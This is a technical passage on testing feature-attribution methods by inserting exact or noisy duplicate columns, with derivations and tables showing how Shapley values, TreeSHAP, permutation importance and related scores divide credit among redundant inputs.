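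Running both the fixed-function test and the refit test can locate a fault that neither would locate alone. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, simulated a linear outcome with ten inputs, five of which had the same coefficient. Two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. For a linear function, permutation importance depends only on an input's coefficient and its spread, so the five should tie whatever the correlation. They did when the fitted model was linear. When Hooker and Mentch trained random forests and neural networks on 2,000 rows and averaged over 50 simulations, the correlated pair outranked the other three. The scoring method was the same throughout, so the difference came from how the flexible models behaved at combinations of values with no training data nearby. Shuffling one of two correlated columns creates such combinations. Permutation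 importance would have passed a test on a fixed linear function, but it would have failed a refit test, which would not have shown why.

### Choosing the copy

An exact copy is the cleanest choice, because the two columns carry identical information and the purpose alone determines the expected scores. But it can trigger special handling. A data-cleaning step may delete identical columns before training, and some software breaks ties between them by column order.

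A rescaled or negated copy avoids identical values but keeps the information. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* counts any one-to-one transformation of a column as a duplicate, so floor area in square feet duplicates floor area in square metres. Decision trees are indifferent to the change of units, since a split depends only on the order of the values. Penalised regression is not. Let the copy be $cx$, and suppose the model needs a total weight of $\beta$ on $x$, so that $w_1+cw_2=\beta$. Ridge regression prefers the pair with the smallest $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is

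$$w_1=\frac{\beta}{1+c^2},\qquad w_2=\frac{c\,\beta}{1+c^2}.$$

The copy then contributes $c^2$ times as much to the prediction as the original. A square metre is about 10.76 square feet, so the square-feet column would account for more than 99 per cent of the effect. Standardising both columns before training removes this imbalance. With a negated copy, $c=-1$, the two contributions are equal but the weights have opposite signs, so adding the raw weights to measure the group gives zero.

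Inserting several copies helps to distinguish between explanations that predict the same drop in the original feature's score when there is only one copy. If a method divides credit equally, the original should keep a half of its score with one copy, a third with two and a ninth with eight. If the trained model uses only two of the identical columns however many there are, the drop should level off. Sengupta and colleagues inserted 1, 2, 4 and 8 near-copies of a chosen input, and as many as 32 when they studied rankings. Adding 32 copies makes the table larger as well as more redundant, so a fair control needs 32 added uninformative columns.

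Some researchers build correlated groups from the start instead of adding a copy to existing data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, generated 5,000 rows with 50 inputs in ten groups of five. They set the correlation within each group to a value between 0 and 0.95 and made the outcome depend on the groups' averages. One way to produce such a group is

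$$x_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,z+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,n_j,$$

where $z$ is common to the group, the $n_j$ are independent noise, and all have variance 1. Every pair in the group then has correlation $\rho$. This design has no natural original, which suits a study of how models share credit among equals, but it also has no before-and-after comparison unless the analyst deletes columns. Caraker and colleagues expected each input to receive a fifth of its group's importance. They warn that this equal division is a chosen target and that others are also valid.

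### Near-copies and the placement of noise

The usual near-copy is $x'=x+s\,n$, where $x$ and the noise $n$ are independent and each has variance 1. The covariance of $x$ and $x'$ is 1, because the noise is unrelated to $x$, and the variance of $x'$ is $1+s^2$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$\operatorname{corr}(x,x')=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

Two near-copies with separate noise have a correlation of $1/(1+s^2)$ with each other, less than either has with the original, so the original remains the most central member of the group. To reach a chosen correlation $\rho$ with the original, the analyst sets $s=\sqrt{1/\rho^2-1}$. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* uses $x'=\alpha x+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,n$, whose correlation with $x$ is $\alpha$. This is the same near-copy rescaled to variance 1. The rescaling also prevents a penalised model from favouring one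 column for its larger spread.

The correlation is worth measuring after the column is inserted. Sengupta and colleagues say their noise has a standard deviation 0.02 times that of the original feature, which implies a correlation of 0.9998. But they report correlations of roughly 0.98 to 0.995, which would require noise of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. A noise *variance* of 0.02 times the original's would give 0.990, within the reported range. The difference matters to anyone repeating the experiment, because a model can distinguish the original from its near-copies much more easily at 0.98 than at 0.9998.

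How a model should divide its weight also depends on which column lies closer to whatever produces the outcome. Suppose first that the outcome depends on the original, $y=\beta x+e$, where $e$ is unrelated noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and only the copy has added noise. A linear model with weights $w$ and $w'$ has an expected squared error of

$$(\beta-w-w')^2+s^2w'^2+\sigma^2.$$

Any weight on the copy adds its noise to the prediction, so the best choice is $w=\beta$ and $w'=0$ for any $s>0$. Least squares reaches these weights with unlimited data. If $s=0$, as with an exact copy, the middle term vanishes and any weights that add up to $\beta$ do equally well, so some other part of the training algorithm determines how the weight is split.

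Now suppose that a hidden variable $z$ with variance 1 produces the outcome, $y=\beta z+e$, and that both columns are equally noisy readings of it, like two cheap thermometers in one room. The expected error becomes

$$(\beta-w-w')^2+s^2(w^2+w'^2)+\sigma^2,$$

and the minimum is at $w=w'=\beta/(2+s^2)$. The model shares its weight because averaging the readings cancels some of their noise. As $s$ shrinks to zero, each column's weight approaches $\beta/2$, whereas in the previous case the original kept the full $\beta$ all the way. A very close near-copy is therefore a poor stand-in for an exact one, since the limiting answer depends on where the analyst put the noise.

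Adding noise to a column of a real table always produces the first situation. Even if the recorded floor area is inaccurate, the near-copy has the same error plus more, so it adds no information about the price. To create two equal readings, the analyst has to replace the original with two separately noised versions. In a simulation, the analyst can also reverse the roles by computing the outcome from the noisy column, and the inserted column should then get all the weight.

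With limited data, the advantage of the cleaner column may be invisible. In the first situation the standard error of the copy's weight is about $\sigma/(s\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ rows. With $\sigma=1$ and 1,000 rows, it takes these values:

| Noise $s$ | Correlation with the original | Correlation between two near-copies | Standard error of the copy's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 1.58 |
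| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.800 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.03 |

If the true weights are 1 and 0, a single sample at $s=0.02$ could easily yield estimates of 2.5 and −1.5. Reducing the standard error of these estimates to 0.1 would take 250,000 rows. An analyst who expects the original to get more weight than its copy needs either a noisier copy or a lot of data.

### Controls and repeated runs

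An extra column can change the scores even if it carries no information. In a random forest, for instance, it changes how often the nodes consider each of the other columns. Kursa and Rudnicki (2010), in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package*, note that random-forest importance is sensitive to the presence of unimportant columns. Replacing the copy with a column of pure noise measures this effect.

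A shuffled copy, which contains the original's values in random order, is usually the better control. It has no relation to the outcome or the other inputs, but it has the same distribution as the original, including the number of distinct values. This matters for trees because, as Hooker and Mentch point out, importance based on split improvements can favour inputs with more places to split. A continuous noise column would therefore be a misleading control for a copy of "number of bathrooms", which has few distinct values.

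Refitting the model without adding a column shows how much the scores vary on their own. If the score for age ranges from 3.7 to 4.4 over twenty such refits, a rise from 4 to 4.3 in a single run with the copy is no evidence of spillover. If age averages 4 at baseline and 3.8 with either a copy or a shuffled copy, the drop comes from adding a column, not from duplication.

These refits should vary the data as well as the model's random seed. Caraker and colleagues crossed seven data seeds with seven model seeds at a within-group correlation of 0.9 and measured how much each contributed to the variance in the importance scores. For the best of 30 tuned models, the model seed accounted for 40.6 per cent of the variance and the data seed for 37.6 per cent. The rest came from their interaction and noise. An analyst who varied only one kind of seed would have badly underestimated the ordinary variation.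 New samples of real data are rarely available, but resampling the rows gives a rough substitute.

Using the same seed before and after adding the copy does not give matched runs. The extra column changes a forest's random column choices, so the seed can match the training rows but not the whole training process. Moving the copy to another position in the table is also a useful check. If the original and the copy swap scores when their positions are swapped, column order determined which one got more credit.

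Averages over runs can hide the most important result, which is whether a method divides the score equally between the original and its copy or assigns it all to one of them arbitrarily. If half the runs give the original 6 and the copy 0, and the other half do the reverse, both columns average 3, just as they would if every run gave each column 3. Recording the larger score as a fraction of the group total in each run distinguishes the two cases. The fraction is 1 under arbitrary assignment and 0.5 under equal division.

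### Shadow features and knockoffs

Methods for selecting inputs also use synthetic columns, but for a different purpose. Boruta, described by Kursa and Rudnicki, adds a shuffled copy of every input, called a shadow feature, and trains a random forest on the enlarged table. A shadow feature can score above zero only by chance, so Boruta uses the highest shadow score as a threshold. It repeats this over many forests, reshuffling each time, and counts how often each real input exceeds the threshold. A statistical test on that count then confirms or rejects the input. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) describes Boruta as a wrapper around an importance measure, which Boruta uses without testing. A copy test evaluates the measure itself and uses a shadow feature only as the shuffled control.

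Knockoffs are harder to make. Barber and Candès introduced them in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2015) to limit the expected fraction of selected inputs that have no real effect. Unlike a shuffled column, a knockoff preserves the original's correlations with the other inputs. *Panning for Gold* (2016) defines the more general "model-X" version, in which swapping any set of inputs with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. The knockoffs must also be independent of the outcome once the originals are known (*A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs*, 2020). A real input is selected if it scores well above its knockoff, which *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) calls a negative control.

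An exact copy satisfies both requirements for a knockoff, since swapping two identical columns leaves the data unchanged and the copy adds no information about the outcome beyond what the original provides. But it is useless as a knockoff, because a method that treats the columns alike will score them equally and never select the original. Knockoff designers therefore want a column that differs from the original as much as the requirements allow, while a copy test needs one that matches it. Copy tests can still use the knockoff rule that swapping an input with its knockoff must swap their importance scores and leave the other scores unchanged. A method that breaks this rule for an original and its copy is using the columns' positions or names.

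### Generating copies with scikit-learn

Boruta's developers tested it on Madelon, an artificial dataset with 500 columns. Five columns determine the class, 15 are linear combinations of those five, and 480 are noise. Boruta confirmed 20 columns and rejected 480. It therefore counts redundant columns as relevant, as a scientist would.

The Python library scikit-learn includes `make_classification`, a generator adapted from the one used to make the Madelon dataset. It creates a table of informative columns, redundant columns that are linear combinations of the informative ones, and noise columns. Its `n_repeated` option adds exact duplicates, drawn at random with replacement from the informative and redundant columns, so one column may be copied twice and another not at all.

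By default, scikit-learn's `make_classification` includes two redundant columns, so an original may be recoverable from other inputs even before duplication; setting `n_redundant=0` avoids this. It also shuffles the columns unless `shuffle=False`, which puts the informative columns first, then the redundant ones, the repeats and the noise. Since version 1.7 the function can also return a label for each column, which marks a repeat as "repeated" but does not identify its original. With the default shift and scale, the analyst can find the original by looking for the column with equal values. Setting either to `None` shifts or scales each column separately after the duplication, so the copies no longer match their originals exactly.

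Calling the generator twice, with `n_repeated=0` and then `n_repeated=1`, doesn't isolate the effect of adding a copy. The total number of columns stays the same, so the repeat replaces a noise column. The extra random draw also changes later draws, including those that choose which class labels to flip. It is safer to generate the table once with the repeat and delete that column for the baseline. The generator doesn't supply correct importance scores, and for a fixed-model test the analyst still has to write the model function.

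### Scoring the result

Let $A_o$ be the original's score before the copy and $A'_o$ its score afterwards. Let $A'_c$ be the score of a copy, and $A_j$ and $A'_j$ the scores of another input before and after. Three quantities describe how the credit has moved:

$$R_o=\frac{A'_o}{A_o},\qquad R_G=\frac{A'_o+\sum_c A'_c}{A_o},\qquad \text{spillover}=\sum_j\bigl(A'_j-A_j\bigr).$$

$R_o$ is the original's ratio and $R_G$ is the group-total ratio. Duplication invariance requires $R_o = 1$ and no change in any other input's score. If the original and one copy split the score equally, without spillover, then $R_o = ½$ and $R_G = 1$. Spillover should also be listed for each input, because gains and losses can cancel in the sum. The ratios are reliable only if the original had a sizeable score before duplication.

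In an invented example, two inputs score 0.6 and 0.4. Adding a copy of the first changes the scores to 0.35 each for the original and the copy, and 0.30 for the second input.

| | Original | Copy | Other input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | – | 0.40 |
| After | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Expected under equal division | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Expected under preservation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Preservation, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

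The group-total ratio is 0.70/0.60, or 1.17, and the spillover is −0.10, so the pair gained importance and the other input lost it. The result fits neither equal division nor preservation, although the original's ratio of 0.35/0.60, or 0.58, looks by itself like a slightly uneven halving.

The last row shows how rescaling scores to add up to 1, as many tools do, can mislead. A method that preserved every raw score would appear to cut the original from 0.60 to 0.375 and to take 0.15 from the other input. The analyst should compute these measures on raw scores where possible. If the scores must add up to 1, spillover is not a separate finding, because any increase in the group's total lowers the total for the other inputs by the same amount.

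The malware experiment shows why the group total is worth reporting alongside the original's ratio. Over 20 pairs of originals and copies, Mohseni and colleagues found that the originals' summed attribution fell from 4.08 to 2.061, which they report as a loss of 0.495, close to the half they had predicted. The copies scored 2.262, so the group total rose by 6 per cent (a ratio of 1.06) instead of staying the same. Some of that growth may reflect retraining, and some may come from the arithmetic if the totals add up absolute values. Contributions of 9 and −3, for example, add up to 6, but their absolute values add up to 12. For local scores, it is safer to add the group's contributions for each row before taking absolute values.

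Sengupta and colleagues measure the original feature's share of its group's total score. With eight near-copies, an equal split would give the original 0.11. On simulated household-energy data, its share was 0.15 with TreeSHAP, 0.39 with permutation importance and 0.85 with their own method, MCIR. MCIR scores the information that an input adds beyond its most closely related neighbours, and the original is the only column in the group without added noise, so MCIR is meant to give it a high share. That high share would be a fault if the columns were required to score equally. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on knowing which column is the original.

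When readers use only the ranking, a rank distance is more relevant than a ratio. Kendall's tau compares every pair of inputs. If $C$ pairs keep their order and $D$ reverse it, then for $d$ inputs without ties

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{d(d-1)/2}.$$

The distance $(1-\tau)/2$ is the fraction of pairs whose order has reversed; the tau-b variant adjusts for ties. The comparison should cover only the inputs present both before and after the copy is added, as Sengupta and colleagues do. They report $1-\tau_b$, which runs from 0 to 2. In the household-energy data, it was 0.67 for TreeSHAP after one near-copy was added. Without ties, that would mean a third of the pairs had reversed.

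In the invented case tau is 1, a perfect match, because the original still outranks the other input. Tau restricted to existing inputs ignores the places that copies take, which someone reading a list of the top few inputs would notice. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) lists top-$k$ intersection among the common measures for comparing attributions. Here the top two columns change from the original and the other input to the original and its copy, an overlap of one half. The top-$k$ version of Kendall's distance also uses order, and treats any column missing from a list as ranking below those on it. It therefore counts the other input and the copy as a reversed pair. The original and the copy tie at 0.35, so the tie-breaking rule determines whether they also count as reversed, and the analyst should fix that rule in advance.

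A single summary score can depend on the units of the attribution scores. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* converts the average change $\Delta$ in an explanation into an index, $1/(1+\Delta)$, which equals 1 when nothing changes. If $\Delta$ is the sum of absolute changes in the existing inputs, the invented case has $\Delta=0.25+0.10=0.35$ and an index of 0.74. Expressing the same scores in units ten times smaller raises $\Delta$ to 3.5 and lowers the index to 0.22, although the method's behavior is unchanged. Dividing $\Delta$ by the total baseline score before computing the index removes this dependence.

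## How Shapley-based scores respond to a copy

An analyst can work out on paper how adding an exact copy of a feature changes the original's Shapley value. The change depends on how the original combines with the other inputs, so no fixed rule, such as "the original keeps half its score", covers every case.

### The effect of one copy

Kumar and colleagues consider two inputs, A and B, and a third, C, that always equals B. Under the conditional value function, knowing C is as good as knowing B, and knowing both is no better than knowing one:

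$$v(B)=v(C)=v(BC),\qquad v(AB)=v(AC)=v(ABC).$$

Take $v(\varnothing)$ as zero. Let $b_0=v(B)$ be B's gain when it comes first, and $b_1=v(AB)-v(A)$ its gain when it comes after A. Without C there are two orders, and B scores $(b_0+b_1)/2$. With C there are six:

| Order | B's gain |
|---|---|
| B, A, C | $b_0$ |
| B, C, A | $b_0$ |
| A, B, C | $b_1$ |
| A, C, B | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 |

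B gains nothing in the last three orders because C has already supplied its information. Averaging the six gains, and doing the same for A with its own gains $a_0=v(A)$ and $a_1=v(AB)-v(B)$, gives

$$\phi_B=\phi_C=\frac{b_0}{3}+\frac{b_1}{6},\qquad \phi_A=\frac{a_0}{3}+\frac{2a_1}{3}.$$

Half of B's old score is $b_0/4+b_1/4$. B's new score is higher than that by $(b_0-b_1)/12$, so the combined score of B and its copy exceeds B's old score by $(b_0-b_1)/6$, and A's score falls by the same amount. The difference $b_0-b_1$ equals $v(A)+v(B)-v(AB)$, which measures how much A and B overlap. If they overlap, the difference is positive and the copy shifts credit away from A. If A and B are worth more together than separately, the difference is negative and A's score rises. B's score halves exactly only when the difference is zero. B would keep its whole score only if $b_0=-2b_1$, which is impossible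 when both gains are positive.

In the house example, the values are 7 for floor area alone, 5 for age alone and 10 for both, so the overlap is 2. When floor area is copied once, each floor-area column scores $7/3+5/6$, or 3.17. The group total rises from 6 to 6.33, and age falls from 4 to 3.67. Age falls because it now comes first in only a third of the orders instead of half. It adds 5 when it comes first, but only 3 when it follows a floor-area column, because the overlap has already been counted.

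The derivation uses only the two lines of equalities, so it also covers value functions obtained by retraining a model on every subset. For this case, with squared error as the loss, *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes the Shapley value as a weighted average of gains, where each gain is the input's removal importance in a model trained on a subset plus that input. A copy's removal importance is zero whenever the subset contains the original but usually positive when it doesn't, so the average stays above zero.

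*The Data Differentiator Framework (DDF)* (2026) nevertheless relies on Shapley values to identify redundant inputs. It scores a candidate dataset by adding its features to an existing model. The "data value score" is the average absolute Shapley value of the new features divided by the largest Shapley value of any feature, old or new. The stated rationale is that a feature duplicating existing information gets a Shapley value near zero. But suppose that floor area has a Shapley value of 6 and age has 2, that they contribute separately, and that the candidate dataset is a second floor-area column. If the two floor-area columns split the credit equally, the values become 3, 3 and 2, and the dataset gets 3/3, the highest possible score, even though it adds no information. It would get the expected zero if the model ignored the new column and the analyst used interventional values. The framework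 reports this score for diagnosis and excludes it from the overall rating, which limits the effect of such an error.

### Three games

Three small games, each with a total value of 1, show the possible directions of change when a feature is copied. In the first, A and B each contribute ½ regardless of the other. In the second, either one is enough for the full value. In the third, both are needed to produce any value. A and B score ½ each in all three games, so the games can't be distinguished by their scores before the copy is added.

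| Game | A after the copy | B and C, each | Group total | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/6 |
| Both needed | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | +1/6 |

Only the first game gives the equal division that many people expect of Shapley values. In the second game, A, B and C are interchangeable, so A shares the loss as if it were another copy. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the same game with two AI models in place of inputs. The models always give identical responses, so each is fully redundant given the other, yet both receive positive credit.

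In the third game, the value requires A and at least one of B and C, which carry the same information. The feature that completes this requirement gets the whole value. A arrives first in a third of the orders, and it gets the whole value in all the others.

With $k$ copies of B there are $k+2$ inputs. A comes first with probability $1/(k+2)$, and otherwise some version of B precedes it, so

$$\phi_A=\frac{1}{k+2}\,a_0+\frac{k+1}{k+2}\,a_1.$$

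For the second and third games this gives:

| Copies | Either suffices: A | Each version of B | Group total | Both needed: A | Each version of B | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 1/90 | 1/10 |
| $k$ | $\frac{1}{k+2}$ | $\frac{1}{k+2}$ | $\frac{k+1}{k+2}$ | $\frac{k+1}{k+2}$ | $\frac{1}{(k+1)(k+2)}$ | $\frac{1}{k+2}$ |

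As the copies multiply, A's score approaches $a_1$, what A adds once B is known, and the total for B and its copies approaches $v(B)$, the value of B alone. With separate contributions, the scores equal these limits from the start, so the group total stays at ½ and each version of B gets $1/(2k+2)$. When both inputs are necessary, B alone has no value, so the group total shrinks towards zero. Adding up the scores of all versions of B therefore recovers B's original importance only in the first game.

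### More than two inputs

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, obtained the general formula while studying data markets, where a seller might list the same data under several identities to collect a larger payment. Let $n$ be the number of inputs before copying, and let $z(c)$ be the original's average gain when it joins $c$ of the other inputs. After $k$ copies, the group total is

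$$\sum_{c=0}^{n-1}\alpha_c\,z(c),\qquad \alpha_c=\frac{(k+1)\binom{n-1}{c}}{(n+k)\binom{n+k-1}{c}}.$$

Without copies, every weight is $1/n$. Copying an input shifts weight towards small $c$, because the first of several versions tends to appear earlier in the random order. Suppose there are three inputs, and one of them adds 3 on average when it joins no others, 2 when it joins one and 1 when it joins both. With weights of 1/3 each, its score is 2. After one copy is added, the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the combined score of the input and its copy rises to 7/3.

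Han and colleagues proved that the group total never falls if the game has diminishing returns, meaning that an input never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one within it. A seller in such a market can profit from duplicating data, and at worst breaks even. The theorem doesn't cover inputs that are worth more together than separately. Duplicating one of those can lower the total, as in the third game.

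The Banzhaf value weights every subset equally and doesn't satisfy efficiency. Adding one copy of a feature leaves the group's total score unchanged. With $k$ copies, the total is $(k+1)/2^k$ times the original score, so a second copy reduces it to three quarters of the original and a third reduces it to half. A test that adds only one copy would therefore miss the change.

### A copied input that loses first place

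In the AND-OR example of Catav and colleagues, where $Y=f_1\wedge(f_2\vee f_3)$ and each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, knowing all three inputs is worth 0.954 bits of mutual information. On average $f_1$ adds 0.549 bits by itself, 0.656 after one other input and 0.750 after both, because its value is clearer when the other condition is known. Applying the weights above to these gains shows how the scores change with each copy:

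| Extra copies of $f_1$ | Each version of $f_1$ | Group total | $f_2$ and $f_3$, each | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.17 | +0.03 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.18 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.18 | +0.06 |

Nearly all of the drop that puts $f_1$ below $f_2$ and $f_3$ comes from dividing its credit among four columns. If the group had kept its full 0.65, each column would have scored 0.16, still below the 0.18 that $f_2$ and $f_3$ each score now but just above their original 0.15. Much less credit moves to the other inputs, about 0.06 in all, and even an unlimited number of copies couldn't lower the group total below 0.549. The group total is a good guide here, since it remains more than three times the score of either $f_2$ or $f_3$.

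The conclusion also depends on the number of copies. An analyst who added only one or two would have found $f_1$ still ranked first.

### Functions written by hand

For a fixed model, the choice between the two value functions can affect the scores more than the copy does. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a house is both large and new, and 0 otherwise. Half of all houses are large and half are new, independently, so the average output is 1/4. For a large, new house the output is 1, and each input gets half the difference of 3/4, or 3/8.

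The dataset now gains a copy of the "large" column, coded 1 for large and 0 for small. One model ignores the copy. A second applies the classifier to each column separately and averages the outputs. A third averages the two columns first and treats the house as large if the average is at least ¾. All three give the same output for every real house.

| Fixed model | Value function | Original | Copy | New |
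|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the copy | Interventional | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Averages the outputs | Interventional | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/8 |
| Averages the columns | Interventional | 5/24 | 5/24 | 1/3 |
| Any of the three | Conditional | 1/6 | 1/6 | 5/12 |

The first two rows follow from the axioms. An input that the function never uses is a dummy under the interventional value function and scores zero. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) proves that adding any number of dummies leaves the other Shapley values unchanged, so there is no spillover. The second model is the average of two classifiers, one that doesn't use the copy and one that doesn't use the original. By additivity, its scores are the average of theirs, so each column gets exactly half the old score. This holds for any function.

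Averaging the columns breaks the pattern. If one column contains 1 and the other 0, their average of ½ is below the threshold, so on artificial rows this model requires both columns to contain 1. The pair's total rises from 3/8 to 5/12, and "new" loses 1/24. Under conditional values, the pair instead loses 1/24 and "new" gains it, because these values depend only on the outputs for real houses, where the output is 1 only if the house is both large and new. The third row also assumes that the software draws the missing columns jointly. If it drew them separately, the model would be a symmetrical three-way AND, and all three inputs would score 7/24.

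Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional scores are the right ones for explaining a model. They reason that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the real-world quantities they record, and that setting one input by hand need not change another. On this view, a score for an unused copy is a mistake. But according to the paper describing *shapr*, interventional values can mislead when inputs are highly dependent, because they rely on outputs at implausible combinations. The third row of the table supports this objection, since its 1/24 of spillover comes entirely from houses that are large in one column and small in the other. The first row supports Janzing and colleagues, because only the interventional scores show that the model ignores the copy. A fixed-model test can confirm that software computes its stated value function, but it can't determine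 which value function the analyst should want.

Conditional Shapley values also give credit to unused inputs in real data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a lasso regression on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features. The fitted model used three of them: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. The other seven still had non-zero conditional Shapley values.

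A near-copy test can mislead when scores are based on conditional expectations. The simplest way to estimate such an expectation is to average the model's output over the training rows that exactly match the known values. If every value in a row is unique, as is common with continuous measurements, knowing any one input singles out that row. The first input in each ordering then receives the entire difference from the average prediction, so averaging over all orderings gives every input the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would make all ten features tie. An original and its near-copy would also tie, and the test would appear to show fair treatment of redundant inputs. Counting rows as matches when they lie within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations reduces the problem, but the two settings produced different scores. Including an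 irrelevant input in the test would reveal the problem, because that input would tie too.

### Why TreeSHAP can give an unused copy nothing

The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP was meant to compute conditional Shapley values for trees, but it gives a score of zero to a copy that no tree uses because of how it handles missing inputs. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) describes a procedure that starts at the top of the tree and, when a split uses a known input, follows the branch that matches the input's value. If the input is unknown, the procedure takes both branches and averages their results, weighting each by the share of training rows that went that way.

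If no split uses the copy, knowing its value never changes which branch the procedure follows, so the copy adds nothing to any subset and is a dummy. Computing a true conditional expectation would require using the copy to infer the original's value, but the tree doesn't record how the two columns are related. Kumar and colleagues make this point about any variable missing from the trees.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* shows with a counterexample that the procedure doesn't compute the conditional expectation even for inputs the tree uses. According to *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), each averaging step uses only coarse information about the inputs earlier on the path.

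If a tree splits on both the original and the copy, their scores depend on which split comes first. Suppose the correct output is 0 for the third of houses with up to 100 square metres, 1 for the third between 100 and 150, and 2 for the third above 150. One tree splits on the original at 100 and then, among the larger houses, on the copy at 150. Another splits on the copy at 150 and then, among the smaller houses, on the original at 100. Both trees give the correct output for every real house. For a house of 200 square metres, that output is 2, which is 1 above the average.

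In the first tree, knowing only the original leads to the larger houses, which average 1.5. Knowing only the copy doesn't determine which branch to take at the first split, so the branches are combined in a weighted average, $\tfrac13\times0+\tfrac23\times2$, or 1.33. Shapley's formula then gives 0.58 to the original and 0.42 to the copy. In the second tree, knowing the copy is enough to determine the output, and the original scores 0.17 and the copy 0.83. Conditional Shapley values would give each feature ½ in both trees.

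These two trees differ on impossible inputs, such as 80 square metres in one column and 200 in the other, so their interventional scores differ too. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) gives a stronger example, with two trees that compute the same function everywhere. Their interventional values agree, but path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks the features differently for a substantial part of the data. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two trees with identical predictions in which one feature's score is positive for one tree and negative for the other. So a zero for an unused copy is not evidence that path-dependent TreeSHAP follows the model's behaviour as interventional values do.

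### Copying the most important gene

Catav and colleagues ran their experiments mainly with the refit version of the Shapley value, training a separate model on each subset of inputs they needed. They compared it with their own score, MCI, which takes an input's largest gain instead of its average gain.

The 2020 preprint used gene-expression data from 571 breast-cancer patients and a logistic regression that predicted which of four subtypes each patient had. The value of a set of genes was the model's average negative log-loss in three-fold cross-validation. Both methods ranked the gene BCL11A first among 50 genes, using 32,768 random orders. The researchers then added three copies of BCL11A and recomputed the scores. They compared each method's rankings before and after the copying with the top-$k$ version of Kendall's distance (0 means no change), counting only the highest-ranked version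 of BCL11A.

| Method | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| MCI | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Removal importance | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Each gene alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under the Shapley value, BCL11A lost first place to the gene that had been third. The distance over the whole list is only 0.04, hardly more than for MCI, because demoting a single gene affects few of the possible pairs. Catav and colleagues attribute MCI's small changes to noise in the estimated values, which is plausible because exact MCI scores can't change.

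They repeated the test on six public datasets with between 11 and 20 features. The top feature's Shapley value fell markedly in all six, but it lost first place only in the heart-disease and wine-quality data. It kept first place by a small margin in the German credit and bike-rental data, and by a large one in the online-shopping and bank-marketing data. Rankings therefore understate the change in scores when the top feature has a big lead. They can also exaggerate instability when features have nearly equal scores. Across all 11 wine features, MCI's ranking changed more than the Shapley ranking (0.18 against 0.05), although MCI's scores barely changed.

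In the 2021 paper, Catav and colleagues replaced the copying experiment on the gene data with a different test. They kept ten genes known to be related to breast cancer and added 40 others, none of which had a correlation above 0.2 with any of the ten. They drew five such sets and compared how each method ranked the ten known genes. The average Kendall distance between rankings was 0.23 for the refit Shapley value, 0.28 for SAGE, which explains one fixed model, and 0.03 for MCI. So the Shapley rankings changed considerably even without near-copies of the important genes. Some of the change in the copying experiment might have occurred with any added columns, and the preprint doesn't report a control with shuffled copies.

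### Twelve noisy versions of the strongest input

A simulation in the 2021 paper isolates the effect of dividing credit unequally. Three independent variables, each with variance 1, determine the target:

$$Y=3A+2B+C.$$

The model is given only noisy versions of A, B and C. The first setting has one version of each, and the second has 12 of A, 4 of B and 1 of C. Catav and colleagues fitted an elastic net, a linear regression with penalties on large coefficients, and used the variance it explained as the value.

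With one version of each, every method ranked the inputs correctly. In the second setting, the refit Shapley value, SAGE and the model's own coefficients all ranked the version of C first, then those of B, then those of A, the reverse of their true importance. Their rank correlation with the truth (Kendall's tau-b) was −0.68 for all three, compared with 0.68 for MCI. MCI's score is effectively perfect, because the true ranking has ties among the 12 versions of A and among the 4 of B, and any method that separates tied inputs can reach at most about 0.69.

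The order of the coefficients reverses because each group's total is split equally among its columns. Dividing 3 among 12 columns gives 0.25 each and dividing 2 among 4 gives 0.5, while C's single column keeps 1. Adding up the coefficients in each group gives 3, 2 and 1, which restores the correct order.

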